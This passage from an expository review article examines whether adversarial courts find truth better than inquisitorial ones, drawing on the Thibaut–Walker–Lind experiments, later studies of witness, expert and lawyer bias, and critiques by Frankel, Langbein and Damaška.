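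These results do little to justify the adversarial process on grounds of accuracy alone. They also depend on the court knowing exactly how much to discount a party's claim. A juror who took the claim of $148,000 at face value would award $18,000 too much.

### Who pays for the search

In *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, Deffains and Demougin (2008) find that the adversarial procedure always achieves a given level of justice at a lower social cost. But they conclude that the inquisitorial procedure may be better because it lets the state control all spending on investigation. In an adversarial system, a person's wealth is the main limit on their spending, which can produce large inequalities, inefficient levels of justice and higher social costs.

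Poverty can also undo the advantage that adversarial procedure has in Shin's model. A court may infer from the driver's silence that the brakes worked, when in fact he couldn't afford a mechanic to inspect them. Public funding for defence investigations would help, and would let a state keep a system in which each side presents its own case without making the search for evidence depend on private wealth.

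### Conditions for the truth rationale

Partisan presentation should produce more accurate findings than a neutral inquiry when most of the following are true:

- The parties want opposite findings on the fact in dispute, so that neither gains from a shared silence.
- Every important fact helps a party who is able to discover it and prove it.
- The parties can't forge evidence cheaply, or the court knows how far to discount what they present.
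- The court knows which party could have obtained the missing evidence and may draw conclusions from its silence. This matters less if both parties can get the same evidence.
- The parties can afford similar searches, or the court knows about the imbalance and corrects for it.
- The court can usually tell which of two interpretations fits the evidence better.
- A neutral investigator with the same budget would find less, because he knows less about the events or because nobody can check how hard he looks.

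## What did Thibaut and Walker's experiments on bias and evidence show?

Economists can work out when partisan presentation should succeed, but they have to assume how lawyers and judges behave. In the early 1970s John Thibaut and Laurens Walker, both at the University of North Carolina, set out to observe that behaviour in the laboratory. With Allan Lind, a graduate student there, they tested two of the main claims for the adversarial process by examining whether hearing two opposed sides keeps a decision-maker from reaching a conclusion too early and whether partisan lawyers search harder for evidence. The group also studied which procedures people find fair.

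### One reader or two

Thibaut, Walker and Lind published the first experiment in 1972 as *Adversary Presentation and Bias in Legal Decisionmaking*. They wrote a case about a man on trial for striking back when he was attacked in a tavern. Students acting as judges had to decide whether he had used more force than self-defence allows. The group used a very similar story the following year. Two friends, Adams and Zemp, have been gambling heavily together and meet at a tavern to talk. Zemp knocks Adams to the floor and throws something at him, and Adams stabs Zemp in the stomach with a piece of glass.

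The researchers broke the 1972 case into 50 short statements of fact. Half of them suggested that the force was justified and half that it wasn't. Before the trial, half of the student judges heard other cases in which the same sort of act was usually unlawful. This led them to expect that the defendant was guilty.

In the adversarial version, one student sat at a table marked "prosecution" and read out the 25 damaging facts, while another sat at a table marked "defense" and read out the 25 favourable ones. In the other version, one person read all 50, still in two blocks. So every judge heard the same facts, sorted the same way, and only the number of readers and their labels changed.

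Damaška reports that the number of readers made no statistically significant difference to students who had not been led to expect guilt. Among those who had, significantly more found the defendant guilty when one person read everything. (A significant difference is one that chance alone would seldom produce, though it may still be small.) The gap was widest halfway through, when the biased students had heard only the damaging facts.

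The halfway result is relevant to the concern that jurors settle on the prosecution's story before the defence calls any witnesses. Students who heard the damaging facts from someone identified as a prosecutor resisted that story better than students who heard them from a neutral reader.

Diamond and Zeisel, a psychologist and a sociologist of law, suggested a reason in their 1977 review of *Procedural Justice*, the book in which Thibaut and Walker collected their studies. People expect a prosecutor to be one-sided and discount what he says, but they are less critical of a speaker they think is balanced. This fits the halfway result well but explains the final verdicts less easily, because by then the students had heard from both sides. If they discounted both speakers equally, their initial expectation should have influenced them more, not less. The explanation works only if biased students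 tended to accept the damaging facts too easily, so that distrust of the prosecutor changed their minds more than distrust of the defence did.

If discounting is the reason, one drawback is that listeners who distrust a prosecutor because of his role will distrust him just as much when he is right.

### Who speaks last

Whichever side the students heard last also had more influence on them. In a companion study, *Order of Presentation at Trial* (1972), Walker, Thibaut and Andreoli varied which side went first and whether each side presented its evidence from weakest to strongest or the reverse. Thibaut and Walker concluded that criminal trials are generally subject to recency effects, meaning that later evidence carries more weight.

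Pennington (1982), in *Witnesses and Their Testimony*, objected that such studies did not follow the order of events in a real courtroom. He kept the structure of a criminal trial, varied the order of the witnesses and their testimony, and found instead that earlier evidence carried more weight. However, in a 2020 article discussed in *Order as a Form of Persuasion* (2022), Engel, Timme and Glöckner reported an experiment that consistently found recency effects, meaning that later evidence carried more weight. They recommended giving the defendant the last word if the goal is to prevent false convictions.

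If jurors give more weight to what they hear last, they are at least not settling on the prosecution's story before they hear the defence. But the same evidence should lead to the same verdict in any order, so an order effect in either direction is a source of error. Having two advocates doesn't remove the effect, because one of them has to go first.

### What the student judges never had to do

Damaška accepted the findings about bias but denied that they had much to do with finding the truth. His main complaint was that the students never weighed evidence. In a real trial, a pedestrian might testify that a car was doing fifty, and the court would have to decide whether to believe her. The students heard established facts that they had no reason to doubt. They mostly had to decide whether the force was justified, which meant applying a legal standard. The experiment therefore left out witnesses,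 cross-examination and everything else that might show a statement to be false.

Damaška thought the students heard something closer to closing arguments than to the presentation of evidence. This weakens the case for the adversarial process even if the experiment worked perfectly. Continental trials also end with partisan summaries, so both systems already have any benefit that two partisan speakers bring at that stage.

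The experiment also had no known correct verdict to compare the students' judgments with, because nobody had established independently whether the defendant acted lawfully. Thibaut, Walker and Lind pointed to a widespread belief that bias is associated with error. Damaška replied that the students who followed their bias may have been correct and those who resisted it mistaken.

The researchers created the bias by giving the students information about similar cases, and such information can be useful. Suppose that 70 of every 100 tavern stabbings are unlawful, and that the remaining evidence is evenly balanced in all of them, so students cannot tell the cases apart. Students who expect guilt and convict in 90 cases would wrongly convict 27 people and wrongly acquit 7. Students who put the expectation aside and convict in 50 cases would wrongly convict 15 and wrongly acquit 35. Wrongful convictions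 would fall from 27 to 15, but total errors would rise from 34 to 50. Damaška notes of the experiment, in a footnote, that fewer wrongful convictions need not mean fewer errors overall.

One could argue that a court should acquit when the evidence is evenly balanced, regardless of what usually happens in taverns. That is a good reason to prefer the second group of students, but it rests on the burden of proof, not on accuracy. Damaška also objected that the case, with 25 facts on each side, was closer than most, so a slight push could decide it. He thought that if the researchers had told the students to convict only when they had no reasonable doubt, even the biased ones might have reached the same verdicts under both procedures.

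His remaining objection is that no judge in the "inquisitorial" version led an inquiry. In both versions, the student judge only listened to facts that somebody else had already sorted into two groups. Students in the one-reader version were therefore as passive as an adversarial judge, but had neither the advocates nor any of the possible advantages of an inquiry.

The experiment is also limited as a test of Fuller's worry that an investigating judge becomes attached to his own working theory, because the students did not investigate anything and were given the theory beforehand. The experimenters could test whether two speakers weaken an existing bias, but not whether running an inquiry produces one.

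Thibaut, Walker and Lind were aware of the problem with the passive judge. They acknowledged in their 1972 article that their version fell short of a pure inquisitorial model, but thought it went a considerable way towards one. Two years before Damaška's article, the *University of Colorado Law Review* published a critique of the experiment, *Legal decisionmaking and bias* (1973), and their reply, *In Response to Professor Brett* (1973).

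### Do partisans search harder?

The other experiment, reported in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973), dealt with lawyers instead of judges. In it, 104 first-year law students acted as lawyers in the case of Adams and Zemp. Each student had five chances to buy facts with points they believed would affect their earnings. Each fact cost more than the last, just as an investigator has to work harder after finding the obvious facts. The students then chose which of their facts to pass on to the judge.

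The researchers varied three things. They told half of the students to advance one man's interests, and said that their pay would depend partly on the verdict. They told the other half to help the judge reach "as fair and accurate a decision as possible", and the verdict did not affect their pay. The article calls the first group client-centred ("partisan" in this report) and the second court-centred. The researchers also told each student which role the opposing lawyer supposedly had. Finally, they controlled whether 25%, 50% or 75% of the facts a student found would favour that student's side.

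The experiments modelled the adversarial process with two partisan lawyers and the inquisitorial process with two court-centred lawyers. The nearest real example of the inquisitorial arrangement was the Soviet criminal courts. A partisan lawyer facing a court-centred one modelled a mixed system like the German criminal court, where the defence lawyer is partisan and the prosecutor is less so.

The table gives the average number of facts that each kind of lawyer bought, combining the groups that faced different opponents.

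| Share of facts favouring the lawyer's side | Partisan lawyers | Court-centred lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 26.0 | 20.3 |
| 50% | 21.0 | 22.6 |
| 75% | 18.3 | 23.0 |

Partisan lawyers bought significantly more facts than court-centred lawyers only when 25% of the facts favoured their side. Lind and colleagues attribute this to the lawyers' different goals. In their account, a court-centred lawyer could stop buying once he felt confident about what had happened. A partisan could also stop if his facts looked good, but one with poor facts had to keep buying until he had something to show the judge.

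These averages are rough because each combines two groups of only eight or ten students. When both lawyers were court-centred, neither had a side, so "25%" and "75%" meant only that the facts favoured one man or the other. These lawyers still bought an average of 19.0 facts in one condition and 23.5 in the other.

Diamond and Zeisel thought this study and the bias experiment were the best in the book, but they doubted that the result for weak cases would hold in practice. Each student's success depended on a single case, whereas an overworked public defender has many and may respond to bad early evidence by seeking a plea bargain and spending the time on a client with better prospects. They blamed the study's design rather than the use of a laboratory, because an experimenter could easily give each student a series of cases and see where the effort goes.

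### What the judge received

Partisans passed on almost nothing that hurt their own clients, while court-centred lawyers passed on nearly the same mix of facts they had found. Partisans passed on slightly more unfavourable facts when the opponent was also a partisan. Lind and colleagues suspected that these students were so keen to win that they misread some bad facts as good ones, and the questionnaires gave this some support. Diamond and Zeisel suggested instead that a lawyer who expects a hostile opponent to reveal a bad fact may prefer to reveal it first, as defence lawyers do when they ask their own clients about past convictions.

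Competition between lawyers did not give the judge more information. The average number of distinct facts the judge received from a pair of lawyers ranged from 18.1 to 20.3 across conditions, with no reliable differences, and the two lowest averages came from pairs of partisans. This is probably because, when the evidence was uneven, partisans with the strong side bought fewer facts, which largely offset the extra facts their opponents bought. A partisan with the weak side bought 27.5 facts on average and one with the strong side bought 17.0, for a total of 44.5, compared with 42.5 for two court-centred lawyers.

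The balance of the evidence did change. In the next table, the first number in each cell is the percentage of facts that favour Adams, who is treated as the client of the partisan in the mixed pair. The figures are approximate, and the 75–25 result for two partisans is their 25–75 result with the parties exchanged.

| Balance the lawyers found | Two partisans | Two court-centred lawyers | Partisan for Adams, court-centred opponent |
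|---|---|---|---|
| 25–75 | 36–64 | 25–75 | 33–67 |
| 50–50 | 50–50 | 50–50 | 60–40 |
| 75–25 | 64–36 | 75–25 | 88–12 |

When each side had a partisan, an uneven balance of evidence moved towards the middle, which helped the side with the weaker evidence. Lind and colleagues considered this an unsuspected effect of the adversarial process, and stressed that it favours the underdog, whether prosecution or defence. In the mixed system, where only one party had a partisan, that party always gained, by 8 to 13 points.

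The mixed column deserves more attention than it usually gets because it is the one meant to resemble a real continental court. If Adams is the accused and his evidence is weak, he does about as well in the mixed system as in the adversarial one (33% against 36%). If the evidence is balanced or in his favour, he does much better in the mixed system, where his lawyer is partisan and the prosecutor is court-centred. On these figures, a defendant with a strong case has little reason to want a partisan prosecutor as well.

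The 36–64 split follows almost directly from the number of facts each side bought. About 7 of the weak side's 27.5 facts (a quarter) were favourable to it, and about 13 of the strong side's 17.0 (three quarters) were favourable to it. If each lawyer presents only favourable facts, the judge hears about 7 from one side and 13 from the other, a 35–65 split. If both had bought 22 facts, roughly the average for the whole experiment, the split would have been 25–75, even though both lawyers were hiding everything unfavourable.

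Lind and colleagues credit the shift to the diligence of the lawyer with the weak case, but the complacency of the lawyer with the strong case contributed as much. If the weak side's lawyer had bought 27.5 facts and the opponent had bought the average of 22, the weak side's share would have been about 29%. If the strong side's lawyer had bought 17 facts and the weak side's lawyer had bought 22, that share would have been about 30%.

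### A correction for bad luck

Lind and colleagues saw a possible benefit in this shift. Investigators never find everything, and what they find may be unrepresentative by chance, which statisticians call sampling error. Suppose that all the evidence about the stabbing, found and unfound, is evenly balanced, but the facts investigators find split 25–75 against Adams. Two court-centred lawyers will pass on that misleading balance, while two partisans will present 36–64, which is closer to the true balance.

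The authors concede in a footnote that if the facts that turned up were representative, the partisans have made a strong case look weaker than it is. A judge who receives a 36–64 split can't tell whether the process has corrected a chance imbalance in the facts or hidden part of a strong case.

Whether the correction helps on average depends on how often the evidence misleads and by how much. Suppose investigators draw 20 facts at random from a very large pool, 5 of them favour Adams, and every true balance was equally likely beforehand. The best estimate of Adams's share of the pool is then about 27%, not 25%, so some correction is right, but 36% is much too high. A large correction would make sense if most cases that reach court are close, because a lopsided set of facts would then be more likely to be an accident.

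The experiment could not settle this. The researchers compared the evidence the judge received with the evidence the lawyers had found, not with the truth about the stabbing, which was fictional. The students playing the lawyers also never argued against each other. Some had no real opponent, and the researchers afterwards paired students whose conditions matched. Nobody could answer a rival's evidence or expose a gap in it, so the study left out much of what might make competition useful.

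### How much survives

Thibaut and Walker believed that their combined findings showed the Anglo-American system to be superior. Diamond and Zeisel thought that the two laboratory procedures differed far more than the two real systems do. Continental lawyers also oppose each other and suggest most of the evidence, and a strong American judge sometimes joins in the questioning. Diamond and Zeisel called some of the laboratory versions of the inquisitorial process parodies, and suggested that the best procedure might lie somewhere between the extremes. Lind and colleagues had themselves warned in 1973 that they were comparing "pure" types, and that the results would apply to a real system only as far as it resembled one of them.

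Damaška accepted one finding about bias, that two opposed summaries counteract an expectation of guilt better than one when a case is close and the facts are already established. This gives some support to a narrow form of Fuller's idea. The results on evidence fit the truth rationale less well. Its defenders usually say that partisans search harder, but in this experiment only partisans with poor evidence did so, and the judge ended up with no more facts than before. The finding that partisans withhold evidence that hurts them is probably the most reliable, since they did it in every condition and any practising lawyer would have predicted it.

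Damaška also proposed a better test. Researchers would film a staged crime, such as a killing by a drunken driver, and list every fact a careful viewer could observe. Other people would watch the film and serve as witnesses, perhaps with a false witness among them. Some judges would first see film clips that led them to expect guilt by giving them preconceptions about what usually happens in such situations. In the inquisitorial trials the judge would then question the witnesses himself, while in the adversarial trials he would listen as opposing lawyers examined and cross-examined them. Each judge would list his findings, and the researchers would check them against the film.

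He admitted that this design had a continental slant, because it separates the facts from the rest of the judgment and rewards precision. But it would provide a way to know when the judge was wrong, which the tavern experiments lacked.

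## What have later experiments found about accuracy?

Damaška wanted researchers to stage a crime on film so they could tell when a court was wrong about it. Psychologists have since used filmed events, but mostly to study one stage of the process at a time, by looking at how acting for one side affects a witness, an expert or a lawyer. Economists have compared whole procedures in laboratory games much simpler than a trial.

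### What a lawyer's interview does to a witness

In *Adversary Pretrial Procedures and Testimonial Evidence* (1980), Sheppard and Vidmar showed a film of a fight to 52 undergraduates in one study and 51 in another. Each witness then spoke to another student, who played either a partisan lawyer or a neutral one. A week after seeing the film, the witnesses testified about the fight.

In both studies, witnesses who had spoken to a partisan lawyer slanted their testimony towards that lawyer's client. The slant also influenced what the people deciding the case believed had happened and whom they held responsible.

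The effect depended on the lawyer's personality. Students playing partisan lawyers who scored low on Machiavellianism, a measure of willingness to manipulate others, often ended up with testimony that hurt their own clients. Sheppard and Vidmar expected trained lawyers to have more influence than students, but acknowledged that real courts may have safeguards the simulation lacked. In 1983 Vidmar and Laird found that being called by one side is enough to slant a witness's testimony.

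If each side prepares its own witnesses, the slants may partly cancel out, but they can't if the pedestrian is the only person who saw the crash. These results therefore give some support to the continental rule against rehearsing a witness's evidence with her.

Cross-examination might expose the slant, but it can also confuse a truthful witness. Wheatcroft and Ellison (2012), in *Evidence in Court*, had 60 people watch a crime and then face a practising barrister in a mock courtroom. The barrister asked some witnesses complicated questions and others simpler versions. Half of the witnesses had received a booklet explaining how cross-examination works and how advocates may mislead them. Those witnesses gave more accurate answers and made fewer errors.

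A booklet that told witnesses nothing about the crime reduced the mistakes they made under cross-examination, so some of those mistakes come from the questioning. But the barrister cross-examined every witness, so the experiment can't show whether they would have been more accurate if a judge had simply asked them what they saw. It also didn't test whether cross-examination catches liars.

### Experts and the side that hires them

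Experts might resist this influence better than undergraduates do, because they have professional training and a duty to be impartial. *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2013) tested this with 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists.

The researchers offered experienced experts a free two-day course on assessing sexually violent offenders, and in exchange the experts agreed to do some paid consulting. According to UVA Health's *Bias in the courtroom*, a press release from the university where Murrie worked, the experts came back a few weeks later and each met a real lawyer, who led half of them to believe they were working for the defence and half for the prosecution. The experts thought they were helping with a large batch of cases, but they all received the same four files.

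The experts scored each offender on two scales. The PCL-R measures psychopathic traits and leaves a good deal to the scorer's judgment. The Static-99R estimates the risk of reoffending and is more standardized. Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores than those who thought they were working for the defence, and the gap was as large as 0.85 standard deviations. With a gap that large, if the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score the offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, rather than the 50% expected if the side made no difference. The effect was clearer on the PCL-R.

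Not every expert showed this bias, and those who did probably didn't notice. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that even after the researchers sent participants their scores, the participants still thought other people were the vulnerable ones. Experts in the public sector suspected private practitioners, and older experts suspected younger ones.

Murrie's experiment matters because it assigned experts to sides at random. Rufino, Boccaccini and colleagues (2012), in *When experts disagreed, who was correct?*, cite earlier findings that state experts in real cases reported much higher PCL-R scores than defence experts. But real lawyers choose their experts, and experts can turn work down. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, suggests that experts' existing attitudes may lead them towards one side. If so, the gap in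 real cases combines the effect of this selection with an effect that begins after hiring, and Murrie's experiment measured only the second.

A newer experiment from Germany added a group of experts working for the court. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) recruited 159 psychologists and psychology students who knew how to assess a witness's credibility. Each participant read a deliberately ambiguous file about alleged child sexual abuse on behalf of the defence, the court or the "accessory prosecution", which represents the victim alongside the public prosecutor.

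Defence experts rated the credibility of the allegation at about 20 out of 100 on average, compared with 28 for the court's experts and 27 for those working for the victim. Differences this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% cutoff, so the researchers did not count them as significant. They did find a significant difference in which evidence participants considered most important, with defence experts emphasizing evidence against the child's account more than the victim's experts did.

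Participants may have followed what they read first rather than acted out of loyalty. The defence's letter of instruction dwelt on weaknesses in the child's account, whereas the court's letter mentioned evidence on both sides. But real lawyers also write one-sided letters, so courts have the same reason to worry either way.

Researchers have found the bias difficult to remove. Otzipka and Volbert asked half of their participants to check each piece of evidence against three competing explanations in a table, which made no significant difference. In *Allegiance bias in statement reliability evaluations*, Sauerland and colleagues gave students letters from the defence or the prosecution and found that the letters influenced their evaluations. Telling the students to consider arguments on both sides or giving them three possible scenarios didn't eliminate the effect. Otzipka and Volbert report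 that Arbiyah and colleagues used the same materials and couldn't produce the bias. The evidence of bias is therefore stronger for paid professionals who have met a lawyer than for students who have read a letter.

A court can reach the right answer even when each side's expert is biased. Suppose an offender's true score is 27, the prosecution's expert gives him 30 and the defence's gives him 24. A court that averages the two gets the true score, but if the defence can't afford an expert, the court hears only the 30. Opposition may also make experts more honest. Guerra, Massenot and colleagues (2022), in a review of earlier experiments, report that competition between two experts in a 2008 experiment by Boudreau and McCubbins led them to tell the truth and improved jurors' decisions.

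### Lawyers who believe their own case

Lawyers are supposed to argue for one side, but they also have to tell clients honestly what their chances are. *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) tested whether they can set aside the advocate's role when judging those chances. Over six semesters, 391 students at two leading American law schools held mock arguments in a real insider-trading case, *United States v. Newman*. They worked in groups of three, with one student speaking for the government, one for Newman, and one playing a Supreme Court justice. In most semesters, they learned their roles in class, read about 1,200 words and argued for ten minutes. They then predicted anonymously which side would win in the Supreme Court.

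About 50% of the students who had spoken for the government expected it to win, compared with 20% of those who had spoken for Newman and 40% of the justices. Chance had largely determined the roles, so the two groups of advocates should have made similar predictions. The gap of 30 percentage points is a sign of bias even though nobody knows what the right prediction was.

Most of the students may still have been unbiased. The same gap would appear if 20% expected the government to win and 50% expected it to lose, whichever side they argued for, and only the remaining 30% expected their own side to win.

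More time with the case seems to make little difference. In the one semester when students received their roles five days ahead, the gap was 29 points. Spamann cites a 2012 study by Eigen and Listokin that found similar bias among students who had typically spent more than 30 hours on a mock appeal. In the last two semesters, half of the students saw a reminder to answer now as a "neutral, sober observer". The gap was 26 points among students who saw the reminder and 31 among in-class students who did not, but the sample was too small to rule out a moderate effect from the reminder.

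One simple remedy has worked, at least with people who weren't lawyers. In a 1997 experiment, Babcock and colleagues asked participants to write down the weaknesses of their own case before negotiating. This eliminated the bias and the failures to settle that it had caused.

Biased lawyers don't necessarily make a court less accurate, because in an adversarial trial a judge or jury decides. The bias may even help. Mill thought people should hear arguments from those who believe them, and a lawyer who took a case for the fee may come to believe in it within an hour. The harm is greater when a lawyer makes a decision alone, such as whether to charge a driver or whether an awkward document would help the other side. Since most cases never reach trial, those decisions may never be corrected.

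Investigators can also pick up the bias, which could affect what evidence exists. In 2008 the law professor Dan Simon and his colleagues had people investigate a university disciplinary case. O'Sullivan (2008), in *The Legal System's Structure and Objectivity*, reports that those who worked for one side reached polarized conclusions, while those who were supposed to be neutral fell in between on average. This seems to favour neutral investigators, although it doesn't show that each of them kept an open mind. The average would have been the same if half had quickly settled on guilt and half on innocence, as Fuller feared. *The Adversarial Bias* (2025), a review article, argues that an adversarial role distorts how people in the legal system interpret evidence as well as what they believe and feel, and that this harm outweighs the benefits of combative lawyering.

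### When the decisive fact is hidden

Block, Parker and colleagues compared complete procedures in *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes* (2000). Each dispute was between "Mr. Right", who deserved to win, and "Mr. Wrong", who deserved to lose. In the adversarial version, the two parties controlled all the evidence and a referee listened passively before deciding. In the inquisitorial version, the referee controlled the inquiry and the parties were only witnesses with an interest in the result. Because the researchers knew who should win, they could count correct decisions, which Thibaut and Walker's group could not do.

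Mr. Wrong knew a fact that would discredit his case. When nobody else had any idea what it was, the inquisitorial procedure brought out more information and the referee decided more accurately. When Mr. Right had a clue about it, the adversarial procedure did better on both measures.

An example suggests why. Suppose a garage warned the reckless driver that his brakes were failing, and only he knows about the warning. The prosecution suspects he was drunk, so it spends its time asking about the bar. In an adversarial court, the driver's side wants to hide the warning, and the prosecution doesn't know to ask about it. An investigating judge knows no more than the prosecution, but she can ask the driver about anything that strikes her as odd, and he can't choose the subject.

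Now suppose the prosecution has noticed a payment to the garage. In an adversarial court, it has both the motive and the power to ask about the payment. In an inquisitorial court, the clue may be useless unless the judge asks the right question or invites the prosecution to suggest one.

If this explanation is right, adversarial procedure should work best between parties who know a lot about each other, such as business partners, and worst between strangers. It should also work better when rules make the parties exchange documents before trial, since documents provide clues. Luban gives partisan lawyers more leeway in criminal cases, for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. The explanation above implies that partisan lawyers should improve accuracy more in civil cases, where the parties are more likely to have dealt with each other before.

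The decisive fact sometimes stayed hidden under both procedures. *Decision making in the absence of successful fact finding* (Block and Parker, 2004) used part of the same data to examine how referees decided in those cases. The referees did not draw conclusions from the better-informed party's silence, although Shin's model assumes that they do. They decided more accurately in the inquisitorial version and were more inclined to divide the money equally in the adversarial version.

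Equal division can give more money to the wrong people than deciding every case against one side. In the earlier example of the 100 crashes, both sides were silent about the brakes in 30 cases, and the brakes had failed in 5 of them. If each case is worth $100, a court that decides all 30 against the driver gives $500 to the wrong people. A court that splits the money gives $50 to the wrong person in each case, or $1,500 in total.

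### Spending, settlement and care

Procedures also influence what people do before they go to court. Guerra and colleagues had 234 students in Lausanne play doctors and patients. A doctor could pay to be careful, which lowered the patient's risk of harm from 50% to 10%. A harmed patient could claim damages of 100 points, and in some rounds the two could try to settle. If they went to court, both chose how much to spend. The researchers then added a head start to the spending of whoever was in the right, and the side with the higher total won. The head start was 20 points in the adversarial version and 70 in the inquisitorial version. The larger head start represented a judge who does more of the investigating.

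| | Adversarial | Inquisitorial |
|---|---|---|
| Average spending per person, no chance to settle | 53.1 | 40.6 |
| Average spending per person after settlement failed | 74.6 | 50.9 |
| Disputes settled, where possible | 51.0% | 43.5% |
| Careful doctors, no chance to settle | 44.6% | 56.0% |
| Careful doctors, settlement possible | 50.2% | 56.8% |

When settlement wasn't possible, an adversarial pair spent about 106 points in total fighting over 100. The prospect of an expensive trial may also explain why more adversarial pairs settled when they could. The difference in care was less certain, and was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for what care cost each doctor.

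Careful doctors won more often in the inquisitorial version, but this isn't evidence that judges find facts better, because the researchers always gave the head start to the right person. A real judge who settled on a theory too early would sometimes give it to the wrong one. Spending in the game also went directly toward winning and never uncovered a fact, so the experiment measured the cost of competition but not any benefit from the facts it might uncover.

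A weak case seems to encourage some people and discourage others. Lind and colleagues found that partisans with poor evidence searched more. In Lausanne, careless doctors, who had weak cases, likewise spent about 26 points more than careful ones, but patients with weak cases spent about 13 points less than patients with strong ones. In another laboratory experiment, *Information Gatekeepers*, opponents paid for the information they gathered. They gathered more when it was cheap for them and expensive for their opponent, which suggests that rich parties don't ease off when their opponents are poor.

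### Combining the stages

Guerra and colleagues knew of only four earlier experiments that compared how well the two systems find facts, and two of the four used the same data. None of the experiments described here followed a case from a filmed event through investigation, interviews and cross-examination to a verdict and compared the result with a judge's own inquiry into the same event. It is therefore unclear how far cross-examination removes the slant that a lawyer's interview introduces, or how often opposing experts' biases cancel out.

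The distortions in these studies mostly begin before the hearing, when a lawyer interviews a witness or a party instructs an expert. Partisanship helps most clearly when a party with a clue controls the questioning. A court might keep much of that benefit with fewer distortions if a neutral official interviewed the witnesses and appointed the experts, and the parties could then question them freely. The parties would need to see the official's file, because their questions would do little good without clues. None of these experiments compared such a court with a fully adversarial or fully inquisitorial one.

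## Does the adversarial process put winning above truth?

Some American judges had lost faith in the trial as a way of finding facts long before psychologists measured how taking a side affects witnesses and experts. Jerome Frank, a federal appeals judge, attacked the trial process in "The Fight Theory vs the Truth Theory", a chapter of *Courts on Trial* (1949). Under the fight theory, the facts come out best when each side fights as hard as it can, but Frank thought that lawyers who fight to win often keep the facts from coming out. Bankowski (1981) explains in *The value of truth* that Frank wanted people who study law to pay less attention to appeals and more to trial courts, where he found the gathering of facts unsatisfactory.

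Marvin Frankel had been a federal trial judge in New York for nine years when he took up the criticism. Frankel (1975), in *The Search for Truth*, argued that the American system "rates truth too low" among the values that courts should serve. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Advocates try to win, whether or not the court gets the facts right.
2. Some effective ways of winning hide evidence or distort it.
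3. A passive judge, who knows only what the parties present, can't repair the damage.
4. So findings become less accurate whenever a lawyer has to obscure the truth to win.

Lawyers can often win a point only if the court makes a mistake. If the two sides contradict each other about whether a driver ran a red light, for example, one of them is wrong, and that side's lawyer can win the point only if the court believes the wrong account.

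Lawyers' tricks make a court that is usually right less accurate, even when both sides have the same tricks and neither is favoured. Suppose that fair presentation of the evidence would lead to the right result in 80 of 100 trials, and that tricks reverse one result in ten, whichever side deserves to win. The tricks then spoil 8 right results and correct 2 wrong ones, which leaves 74 right. The effects don't cancel out because there are more right results to reverse than wrong ones.

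The argument has two weaknesses. Defenders of the adversarial process rely on the opposing lawyer, not the judge, to repair the damage. And even if an adversarial court makes many mistakes, another kind of court might make more.

The legal scholar John Langbein argued in "The German Advantage in Civil Procedure" (1985) that Germany's judge-led civil courts work better than American ones. Ronald Allen and three co-authors replied in 1988 that his research was incomplete and did not support his conclusions. Ten years later, "The German Advantage Revisited," by the German judge Bohlander, compared both accounts with his own experience on the bench.

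### Coaching a witness

Damaška explains how preparing a witness can change what she remembers. She senses what the lawyer hopes to hear and may unconsciously fill gaps in her memory to match. By the trial, she may remember these additions as things she saw.

Suppose the pedestrian looked up at the sound of the crash and isn't sure what colour the light was. The prosecution's lawyer believes it was red and goes over her account with her three times. In court she remembers a red light. Cross-examination may not reveal the change, because she isn't lying and may be more confident than she was on the day. In experiments with a filmed fight, Sheppard and Vidmar found a similar slant in witnesses' accounts after a single interview.

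Lawyers can also shape a client's story deliberately. Frankel cites the novel *Anatomy of a Murder*, in which a lawyer tells his client what sort of facts would support a defence of impaired mental capacity, and the client then supplies them.

A judge-led inquiry is a good remedy for coaching because neither side rehearses the witness. Damaška notes that all questioning distorts memory to some extent, but thinks the danger is smaller when the questioner is less one-sided. Langbein reported that a German lawyer who contacts a witness out of court commits a serious ethical breach. Bohlander doesn't consider such contact a serious breach if the lawyer doesn't try to influence the witness, though he had never known a lawyer to look for evidence that the client didn't already have.

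Judges can also distort testimony. German civil judges usually dictate a summary of it, and Allen and his co-authors cited a study suggesting that judges may change what a witness said or steer the witness towards their own view of the case. Bohlander admits that judges often polish a witness's wording to save her embarrassment, but he considers this harmless as long as the meaning stays the same. The witness and the parties have a right to hear the record and suggest changes, but they usually waive it when the judge dictates the record in front of them.

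This objection is weaker than the one against coaching, because a full recording would show where the judge's summary departed from the testimony, but nobody can restore a memory that a lawyer has altered.

Adversarial courts could reduce the problem without handing the questioning to a judge. Frankel suggested studying countries where investigators "freeze" the evidence, for example by taking statements soon after the event for later use in court. If the pedestrian had said on the day of the crash that she wasn't sure about the light, and the jury could hear that statement, the defence could use it to correct her testimony.

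### Cross-examining an honest witness

A cross-examiner can mislead a jury using only true answers. He might ask the pedestrian whether she had been drinking wine that evening and sit down as soon as she says yes, before she can add that it was one glass, four hours earlier. Frankel describes questions like this, which stop just short of an inconvenient answer. The other side can often correct the false impression by asking her how much she drank, so the tactic works best against a party whose lawyer is inattentive.

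Freedman argued in 1966 that a criminal defence lawyer must try to discredit a prosecution witness even when he knows she is telling the truth. As Frankel points out, Freedman's first justification was that a clash between opposing advocates is the most effective way to find the truth. Discrediting a truthful witness doesn't help find the truth in that trial, but a general practice of attacking every witness might still help overall if truthful witnesses seldom break down.

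John Henry Wigmore, an American authority on evidence, called cross-examination the greatest engine ever invented for discovering the truth. Langbein, quoted in Bryant's *Justice and Advantage in Civil Procedure*, dismissed this as "nothing more than an article of faith". Langbein was right that Wigmore had asserted the claim without showing it to be true, but it doesn't follow that questioning by a judge works better.

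In a German civil court, the judge can stop lawyers from questioning a witness abusively, and Bohlander says that a well-prepared judge leaves them few questions to ask. This probably protects honest witnesses better than an adversarial trial does, but it may also protect mistaken ones, because a judge who has read the file and finds a witness convincing has little reason to press her. Allen and his co-authors made a similar objection, arguing that an active judge prejudges the evidence instead of assessing it impartially.

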